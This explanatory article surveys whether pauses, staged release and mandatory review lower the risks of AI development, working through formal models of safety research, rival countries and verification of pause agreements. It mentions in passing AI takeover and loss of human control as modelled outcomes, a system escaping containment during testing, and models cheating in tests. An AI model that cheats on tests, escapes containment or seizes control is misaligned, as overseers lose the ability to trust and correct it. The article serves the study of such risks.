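# Whether pauses, staged release and mandatory review change the outcomes of AI development

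## What counts as a delay changing an outcome

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate them, can delay a system by pausing work on it, releasing it to a few people first, or requiring a review before it goes ahead. People who favour such delays expect them to prevent accidents and misuse. Sceptics reply that the same system arrives anyway some months later, with the same faults, and perhaps from a less careful company. The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

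### Pause, staged release, mandatory review

A pause is a stop in the training, internal use or release of an AI system, for a set time or until some condition is met. During training, a developer's computers process large amounts of data and adjust the model, the mathematical core of the system. The 2023 letter called only for a pause in training. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that AI research in general could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 included a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

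In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a few users, or releases it in a limited form, and widens access later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it published in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. This delayed wider access but not training. More recently, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview gave the model to selected defenders of computer systems before others.

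A mandatory review is an examination required by law or another binding rule, either of a system before its release or of an incident afterwards. Later in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI, David Manheim proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the agency would readily approve small models and test new frontier models, the most capable of their day, for abilities such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Such a review delays release, or training if the developer needs approval before starting. The milder laws now in force may delay nothing. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research initiated by governments, lists California's SB 53, which sets rules on incident reporting, but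 a report delays nothing until somebody has the power to act on it.

Whether a delay changes an outcome depends a good deal on which activity it stops. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates internal deployment (the developer's own staff use the system), external deployment (customers or the public use it) and model release (outsiders receive the trained model to study, modify or build into their own products). Keeping a model from the public may be enough if the worry is that criminals will use it, but a staged release does not reduce the danger from what the model itself might do on the developer's computers. That is presumably why *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post on partial pauses, gives rules that restrict the deployment of language models but not their training as an example of badly aimed regulation.

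### The same event, later

A delay changes an outcome if the outcome differs from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the delay. The outcome can be the harm done, the safety of the system, or the decision to release it at all. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the company launches it in June instead of March. If as many people are harmed from June to August as would have been from March to May, the delay has only postponed the harm. The comparison has to cover the same length of time after launch in both cases. A count of injuries that stopped at the end of May would make the delay look successful because the chatbot had not launched yet.

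Postponing a harm has some value. If a three-month delay in releasing a chatbot means someone is harmed in June instead of March, that person had three more good months, which is worth something when the harm is very large. But users also waited three months for the chatbot's benefits. A delay that only moves everything later is justified only if postponing the harms is worth postponing the benefits. To do more than that, a delay has to work through at least one of four routes, or meet a special case in which time alone is enough.

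A delay can change an outcome by giving people time to fix a problem before a system is released. Engineers might retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests, or hospitals might patch software that an attacker would have used. Whether the delay made a difference depends on whether the same people would have done the same work anyway. The 2023 letter did specify work for its proposed pause. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check that everyone followed them. The letter also listed new regulators, liability rules and public research money. The Future of Life Institute conceded that these measures would take longer than six months, so the pause was more a way to gather political will than enough time to finish the work.

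A delay can change an outcome if information arrives in the meantime that alters or cancels the decision. OpenAI said in its report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that it planned to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. This works only if some possible finding would lead to a different decision. If a company will release a model on 1 June whatever the tests show, the tests don't change the release, though they may still be good science. In the mathematical model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by developing it further, which is risky because they cannot undo the development, and by waiting, which means going without its benefits. A pause therefore allows more learning from waiting but less from development.

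A staged release may expose fewer people to a model's faults while they are being found. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a gradual release gives the developer more time to find weaknesses and limits the damage when one turns up. Its method assumes a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every copy. Without that control, the model can become widely available before the planned stages are complete. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but the model's weights (the trained numbers needed to run it) leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

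The prospect of a delay can also change what developers do beforehand. A developer who knows that a failed review will cost three months of sales has a reason to test early and fix what it finds. It may then pass at once, and a study of actual delays would miss the effect. Such incentives can also make development less safe. Nora Belrose, arguing against a pause in 2023, predicted that companies would build models that avoid the legal definition of "frontier" on a technicality, and that the least safety-minded researchers would go to work, remotely if necessary, for laboratories in countries without a pause.

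A delay can also change an outcome through time alone if the danger has an end date. If a company holds back a voice-cloning tool for the last fortnight before an election and releases it the morning after, the delay protects that election even though nobody has learned or repaired anything. The tool can still do harm at the next election. Most of the dangers that people raise about frontier models have no end date, and a delay can even add to the risk. If a risky system stays in use while its developer waits to build the next one, every month of waiting is another month of exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives this result for a pause in which nobody learns anything and computing power stays constant. If computing power grows during the pause, the developer afterwards moves faster through the later levels of capability, which can reduce exposure by more than the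 wait added.

### A worked example

An invented case illustrates the difference between waiting and staged release. A company has an assistant with a million prospective users and a flaw that nobody knows about, which causes one serious failure per 10,000 user-months (a user-month is one person using the product for one month). If a failure occurs, the company notices it and repairs the flaw by the end of that month.

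Releasing to everyone at once gives 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 failures in the first month and none after that. If the company instead waits three months without testing anything, the same 100 failures happen in month four.

Suppose instead that 10% of users go first. They produce about 10 failures in their month, and the company repairs the flaw, so the other 900,000 people never encounter it. With 1% of users, the trial produces about one failure on average. When rare failures strike independently with an expected number of *x*, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*x*), which is 37% for *x* = 1. If the company sees none, it opens the assistant to everybody with the flaw still in it, and about 100 failures follow. The average total is therefore 1 + 0.37 × 100, or about 38, nearly four times the total with the larger trial.

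| Plan | Average failures during the trial | Chance that the trial reveals nothing | Average failures up to the end of the first month of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | no trial | – | 100 |
| Three idle months, then everyone | no trial | – | 100 |
| 10% of users for one month | 10 | under 0.01% | 10 |
| 1% of users for one month | 1 | 37% | 38 |
| 1% of users for up to three months | 1.5 | 5% | 6.5 |

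A smaller trial exposes fewer people to a flaw but is less likely to detect it before everyone else is exposed. For a one-month trial, the average total number of failures is *x* + 100*e*^(−*x*), which is lowest when *x* is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. At that point the trial includes 4.6% of users, and there are between five and six failures in all. The company cannot calculate this best size, because it does not know the failure rate of a flaw it has not found. The last row of the table is perhaps more useful. There, the company collects user-months from a small group during the same three months that made no difference when it sat idle.

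Software firms already release this way. *Towards Enterprise-Ready AI Deployments* (2019) describes "canary" deployments, in which engineers route a small percentage of traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. It also describes a refinement in which engineers use the new model only when its confidence is above a high threshold, use the old model otherwise, and lower the threshold as they gain experience. This reduces exposure to the new model further, but it also limits the early trial to easy cases, where flaws are least likely to appear.

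Several assumptions in the example favor staging. One is that the first users resemble later ones, but vetted partners will not attempt the misuse that strangers will. Another is that the harm appears within the month. The example also assumes that one failure is tolerable. If the first failure could kill thousands of people, no trial group is small enough, and the developer has to find the flaw before anyone uses the system. A trial without failures is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the true rate were three failures per 10,000 user-months, a one-month trial with 1% of users would have a 5% chance of showing none, and full release would then bring 300 failures. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that if red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, fail to find risks, this does not imply that the risks are low.

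### The pauses people distinguished in 2023

The participants in the 2023 debate all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help, partly because they meant different things by "pause". *Pause For Thought* sorts their proposals into types, three of which differ in the purpose of the pause.

A simple pause stops everyone for a fixed period, as the open letter asked. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it. Laboratories would probably have needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed nothing. If the pause did delay training, better chips would accumulate in the meantime and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ended (an overhang), and developers who ignored the pause would gain on those who observed it. The benefit would have been extra months for alignment research, the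 study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

Supporters of a surgical pause want the leading developer to stop just before its systems become dangerous, because researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. They want the pause to last no longer than the developer's lead over less careful rivals allows. The plan depends on knowing when the danger begins and how large the lead is, and nobody knows either. One answer is to let a test result trigger the stop, though the timing then depends on the quality of the test. The safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare contain such "if-then" commitments. Under OpenAI's, for instance, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard.

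A regulatory pause lasts until a working regulator exists. Most of its benefit comes after it ends, because the regulator can then block releases. *Pause For Thought* expects the regulator to be overcautious, and compares it to drug approval, where approved medicines are mostly safe but many patients die waiting for others. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad one thinks the unreviewed systems would be. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, objected to dividing pauses into kinds. She wrote that most people who demanded a pause wanted one long enough for either the research to succeed or the rules to arrive. Matthew Barnett feared a long pause because temporary bans tend to become permanent.

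### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a delay, and the effect of a delay is harder than usual to estimate because developers and regulators hold back the systems that worry them. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If we compared those models with others released without extra precautions, the precautions might well appear to go together with danger, even if they made the models safer.

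Harm that a delay prevented leaves no trace either. In the worked example, the company that tried its assistant on 10% of users recorded 10 failures, and its records don't show the 90 it avoided. Delays that never took place are also hard to judge. *Technology Speed Limits* says the 2023 letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. That was a reasonable judgement in June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer, but it is based only on what happened without a pause. Nobody knows yet what six months of work on safety protocols would have produced.

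Harm that does occur also needs careful counting, because use grows so fast. If a repair halves the failure rate while the number of users rises tenfold, total failures rise fivefold even though the repair worked. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore divides harm by exposure. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, estimated harm rose but use rose considerably faster, so the chatbots seemed to be getting safer per use. Total harm and harm per use both matter, and a delay can reduce either without reducing the other.

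Finally, a company that pauses usually also tightens its security, adds filters and narrows access. Safety engineers recommend several independent layers of defence so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them, but when a company adds them all at once, nobody can tell afterwards which one worked. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these practices reduce risk in the real world, and they judge it too early to assess the new legal requirements.

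Researchers can't observe the same case both with and without a delay, so they study the question in several ways. A formal model specifies both histories, which makes the comparison exact, but only for an invented world. A randomised experiment assigns delays by chance, so worried officials can't choose to delay the dangerous cases. Economists who study drug approval and other regulated fields look for natural experiments, in which a rule or accident delayed some cases but not similar ones. Histories of research moratoria and grounded aircraft describe in detail how people used the time, but usually have no comparison group. The record of AI releases, pauses and reviews is direct evidence about AI, but it is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

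## Models of one developer: when extra time lowers risk

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claimed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model)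 and what he calls "operational excellence".

His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. It instead proposes speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had published more detailed proposals in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* offers the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. It could instead set minimum shares of that computing power for particular uses, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish. A third option is to forbid companies to use any model less than nine months old for AI research. The group prefers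 the fourth, a cap on risk, if competent people run it. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would hold it below, say, 1% per month.

The AI Futures Project also gave figures for the risk, "for the sake of example". It supposes that, at full speed, going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap on risk might lower that chance to around 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

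### The value of a month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled these proposals mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, one laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research over the 18 months. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard at any moment is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386.

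Gan divides the hazard into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, regardless of speed. So if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. The full expression for the monthly hazard is

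[*h* + *k* × (speed of capability gain)] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model and *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. Most importantly, knowledge gained from today's model also protects against every later one.

Now suppose the laboratory pauses briefly and afterwards carries on exactly as it would have done. Call the knowledge it gains per month of pause *m*, the total hazard still ahead *A*, and the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model *w*. A month of pause removes roughly a fraction *m* of everything still ahead, which saves *mA*, and it costs *w* in extra exposure. The value of the month is

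*mA* − *w*.

If *m* is 0, an extra month has no benefit and its value is −*w*. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.0861 (a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard), *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235. The value of a month is therefore 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117, measured in hazard avoided.

A 12-month pause adds 12 × 0.0861 = 1.033 to the stock of knowledge. That multiplies the hazard ahead by *e*^(−1.033), or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018 to the hazard, less than 12 × 0.00235 because the model in use becomes safer as the researchers learn. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe. If the researchers had learned nothing during the pause, waiting would have added 0.028 and raised the probability from 75% to 75.7%.

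Gan chose the value of *m* that makes a 12-month pause produce the fall from 75% to 40%, so the fall is an assumption rather than a finding. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments. The group's 40% was a guess about what a cap on risk could achieve, and Gan assumed that the cap could be treated as a year's pause at the start.

The model helps show which quantities matter. At the start, the benefit term *mA* is about 50 times the harm term *w*, because the first model in the scenario is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes from later ones. An early pause would therefore lower risk as long as safety research were more than about a fiftieth as productive as the model assumes, though the reduction could be small. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, with *A* and *w* unchanged, the formula gives a 72% probability of catastrophe after a year's pause, compared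 with 75% without one.

Pausing for a year of research still removes over 60% of the hazard in the model even if the original danger is much smaller. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, far below the AI Futures Project's 75%. If every hazard shrinks in proportion, so that full speed carries a 10% risk, the year of research reduces it to just under 4%. The absolute reduction is much smaller, however, and customers lose just as much from the delay.

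### What the laboratory does while it waits

The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would use all computing power to serve customers. Gan compares this with pauses in which safety research continues. At full speed, the laboratory in the scenario gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so a pause frees half of it for other uses.

| Computing power for safety research during the pause | Speed of learning | Value of a month at the start | Latest start at which a short pause still lowers risk | Probability of catastrophe after 12 months' pause at the start |
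|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all serves customers) | half the usual | 0.057 | month 14.8 | 57% |
| The usual 5% | usual | 0.117 | month 15.9 | 40% |
| 55% (the usual 5% plus the freed half) | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | month 16.7 | 15% |

The 0.057 and the 57% come from using half the usual *m* in the formula. The difference between 57% and 15% is larger than the difference between no pause and the customers-only pause, so what the laboratory does during the year matters at least as much as whether it pauses.

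The learning speeds in the table are also assumptions. In the model, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a laboratory also learns by studying the models its customers use, so a customers-only pause still reduces risk. If laboratories learned almost nothing from ordinary use, that pause would be almost useless. The other half of the learning has diminishing returns. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the share it receives by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

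### Early or late

In the table, all three kinds of pause stop lowering risk near the end of the 18 months. Capability in the scenario rises slowly for a year, then accelerates as AI systems do more of the research, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A laboratory that stops in month 16 still has about two thirds of the danger ahead of it, but its current model is already so dangerous that a month of waiting adds more danger than the new knowledge removes. The first month of a pause lowers risk the most, and each later month lowers it less.

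The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is riskiest and when smarter AI systems can help with alignment, which makes each month more valuable. In terms of the formula, it claims that *m* rises with capability. A related worry is that lessons from early models might not carry over to later ones.

Gan models a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research, and tests two assumptions separately and together. If research is three times as productive at the end as at the beginning, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of all knowledge becomes useless over the full range of capability, the best start is month 2, though the gain over starting immediately is negligible. If both assumptions hold, the best start is month 9, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9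 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start.

The three-point gain from waiting is small, and a regulator who waits too long loses it. A pause that starts at month 13.5 cuts the probability by 43.2 points, slightly less than one that starts immediately. This counts against planning on a late pause, but the model assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system arrives. If the danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained late also lowers the risk throughout that later period. Gan finds that late delays can be worthwhile in that case, and also when research becomes more productive as capability or computing power grows.

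The calculations so far assume that the laboratory resumes work at its previous pace after a pause. In the scenario, however, computing power doubles every six months, so the laboratory can partly catch up. A year's pause at the start, in which nobody learns anything, then adds 0.028 of exposure during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. The benefit comes from racing after the pause, and it depends on step hazard being the same at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, catching up could add risk, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

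A steady slowdown affects risk differently from a pause. Gan proves that if safety research produces nothing, a permanent cap on the share of computing power for capability research always increases the total hazard, even though computing power keeps growing. Reserving enough computing power for customers and safety to stretch the 18 months to 30 would add 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The rule against using recent models for AI research would add 16.8 points, because it slows the laboratory most at the end, when the models are most dangerous.

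Productive research improves the results, though not for every rule. Gan tests each rule under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lower the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and so does a pause devoted to safety research, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the cap on monthly risk ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which considers the cap the ideal policy, but it partly reflects how the simulated laboratory complies. The laboratory carries on as usual until it reaches the cap and only then slows down. One that anticipated the cap could put more into safety research from the start.

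### Waiting once the system exists

Gan asks whether a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, and reports customers' losses separately. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* whether a delay would be worth it for the people who have to wait. He compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which here is ordinary mortality. People alive today have on average about 40 years left, and he supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could extend that to 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

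That compares launching now with never launching. If researchers can reduce the risk by working on it, waiting may be better than either, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, with an initial risk of 20%, waiting isn't worthwhile if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is about eight months if it removes 10%, 2.6 years if it removes 50%, and under ten months if it removes 99%. The best wait is longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Choosing the length of a pause therefore requires some estimate of how fast safety work reduces the risk.

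Bostrom doubts that safety research advances at a constant rate. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can test it in confined conditions and perhaps use it to help with the work, so progress speeds up sharply. Progress slows after they solve the easy problems. In one set of numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

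With those rates, a 20% risk falls to about 14% in under four months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years would only lower it to 8%. The best time to launch is usually when one phase ends and a slower one begins. That means waiting 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. If the decision-maker can also control how fast the system arrives, Bostrom calculates that it is often best to rush to build it and then pause before launch. With a 20% risk and a system still five years off, the best plan is to build it at once, wait 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

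This is quite different from Gan's advice to pause at the start, and the two models make different assumptions about what happens during the wait. In Gan's model, a paused laboratory still has its latest system in use, so *w* becomes large as capability rises. Bostrom assumes that the finished system stays off the market while researchers work on it, and that the main harm from waiting is ordinary deaths. He also considers that near-finished systems could make the world more dangerous. If they doubled the death rate during the wait, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. The case for a late pause therefore depends on keeping a very capable system contained, and would fail if the system escaped during testing or leaked to criminals.

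The preference for rushing also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for another paper. A catastrophe that kills everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, and if those lives matter, even a small reduction in risk would justify waiting a few years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays. The preference for rushing also depends heavily on the assumed medical benefits. If a superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would drop from 97% to 33%. Neither point affects the idea that safety work goes faster once researchers have the real system, but that idea is a plausible assumption, and nobody has measured a rate of 70% a year or any other.

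### Letting the evidence decide

A developer would not know its system's risk in advance, so Bostrom's testing model starts with seven possible levels, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the developer runs another test, updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working. Unlike a fixed delay, the best policy in the scenario described above adjusts the wait to the test results, so a system that started at 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years.

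A policy that responds to tests can never do worse on average than the best fixed delay, because the developer could always ignore the results. In Bostrom's eight scenarios, such a policy raises expected value by 0.06% to 3.58%. He attributes the small gains to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. Higher expected value doesn't always mean lower risk. In one scenario, tests reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthen the average wait by more than a year. In another, they bring the launch forward by two years and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer spends less time waiting to launch systems that pass. These results assume that a failed test actually delays the launch.

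Economists have studied similar problems for new technologies in general. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025), both cited by Gan, model societies that adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. In these models, delay can help even if the technology gets no safer, because people may discover before they depend on it that it is more dangerous than they thought. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know how the evidence will arrive, and show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee in the worst case. This suits a regulator who, unlike Bostrom's developer, cannot assign probabilities to seven levels of risk. But the worst-case standard is cautious, and may hold back a technology that turns out to be harmless.

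### How much safety a month of research buys

In these models, extra time lowers risk if people use it to reduce later danger by more than the waiting adds. Whether that is true of AI depends mostly on *m*, which Gan says nobody has measured. Measuring it would be hard because humanity has not lost control of AI, so researchers cannot count such events before and after a year of safety work. They can count lesser failures, such as cheating in tests, but they would still have to know what a drop in cheating implies for a more capable successor. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would rather make companies publish the work, which would leave them little to gain from passing off one as the other.

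Amodei's case for slowing down is largely a claim about this number. He says that researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023 and can learn a great deal from today's, which amounts to saying that *m* used to be close to zero and is now high. He may well be right, but we can't infer how much safer the next model will be from how much there is to study. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) criticizes him for asserting, without argument, that good practice and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level.

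In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is not nearly enough and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Gan's formula shows how both views can be reasonable. With computing power held constant, lowering the risk from 75% to 5% takes a pause of about 19 months if all the freed computing power goes to safety research, and almost four years if safety research keeps only its usual share. If research is half as productive as assumed, the pause has to last about three and a half years even with all the freed computing power going to safety research. These figures assume that the last month of research is as productive as the first. With diminishing returns of the kind Bostrom expects, all of these pauses would have to be longer.

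A government that makes promises about AI risk has to make them before it knows whether it can keep them. Gan considers a government that promises that the catastrophe hazard across three companies will never exceed about 5% a month, and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, since by then a rival might have caught up. By the end, safety knowledge has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The safety research and the development itself both have to fit into 30 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

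At least one plan works if productivity is 0.69 times the assumed level or more. In this plan, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then repeats the development it would have done anyway, which now takes only an eighth of its enlarged computing power, and gives the rest to safety. At the minimum productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. However, they get nothing for the first 30 months, so a company would need a lot of money or a legal obligation to go through with the plan. The plan also fails, even at the assumed productivity, if half of the early safety lessons are lost as capability rises.

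If the government drops the deadline and keeps only the cap on risk, the laboratory slows down for as long as it needs to meet the cap. In Gan's scenario, the delay is a year at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. With a pause of fixed length, the delay is known in advance, but nobody knows how much safer the next model will be.

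## Models with rivals and attackers: who is actually delayed

A laboratory that pauses delays its own next model, but its rivals may carry on. Similarly, withholding a model may not delay an attacker who can use another model or get the same one another way. In these cases, the delay changes less than an analysis of a single developer would suggest, and it can do harm if it mainly holds up careful people.

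### When the leader stops and the follower doesn't

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the 18-month scenario. This follower starts six months behind and develops AI at full speed whatever the leader does. It advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fastest when the leader is far ahead, because there is more to copy.

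Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then moves at speed *a* + δ*G*. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, and its speed drops towards *a*. It draws level after

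ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes twice the original lag, or 12 months for a follower that was six months behind. A follower that learns nothing from the leader needs only six.

Gan assumed the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up, which the AI Futures Project had proposed as rough judgments, and set the rate of diffusion to match them. His full calibration, in which computing power keeps growing, implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, but nobody has measured that share.

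In this illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers it to 29%. That result also depends on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country reaches the top level of capability, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the loser's AI. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

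### National rules with a rival abroad

The table gives the global probability of catastrophe under several policies that the leader might adopt on its own.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
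| Fixed shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |
| No AI research with recent models | 87% | 97% |

If we ignore the follower, the cap on risk lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule against using recent models for research lowers it to 68%. Counting the follower, both policies raise the global risk above that of an unrestrained race. They slow the leader most near the end, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two countries then have very dangerous models at once, and the second has done less safety research. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the unrestrained race to 47 under the cap. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period and avoid most of this problem.

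A government that judges such a rule only by the risk from its own companies could therefore choose one that makes the world less safe. This is more likely if the follower is close behind, careless and unwilling to slow down, and Gan assumes all three. The follower in the simulation never reacts to the leader.

### How long an agreement can last

The two countries could instead pause together. In the scenario, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, or 79% if the danger lasts until both finish. Neither country falls behind, so the pause can continue past month 12, but each needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power doubles every six months, which makes a secret programme faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6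 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between them stays the same.

Gan uses a small game to work out when this breaks an agreement. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance. Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, so within a window of *w* months they catch a cheat with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat who gets caught ends up in a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

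1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, or a 32% chance of detection. Inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would accept the agreement |
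|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both also carry out the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | never |

The AI Futures Project's own plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, longer than any entry in the table. But the dates deserve little trust. Gan says no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs. When he uses the scenario's own risks in the game, the countries accept the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4, and if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, they accept it only until month 0.1. The game also assumes a temporary lead is worth having. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day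 overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. Negotiators can't judge how long a pause will hold from the capability gap when it begins, and this finding is more dependable than the dates.

### The overhang argument

Computing power that builds up during a pause may also cause problems when the pause ends. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that this overhang could make pausing worse than not pausing. The argument depends on several premises.

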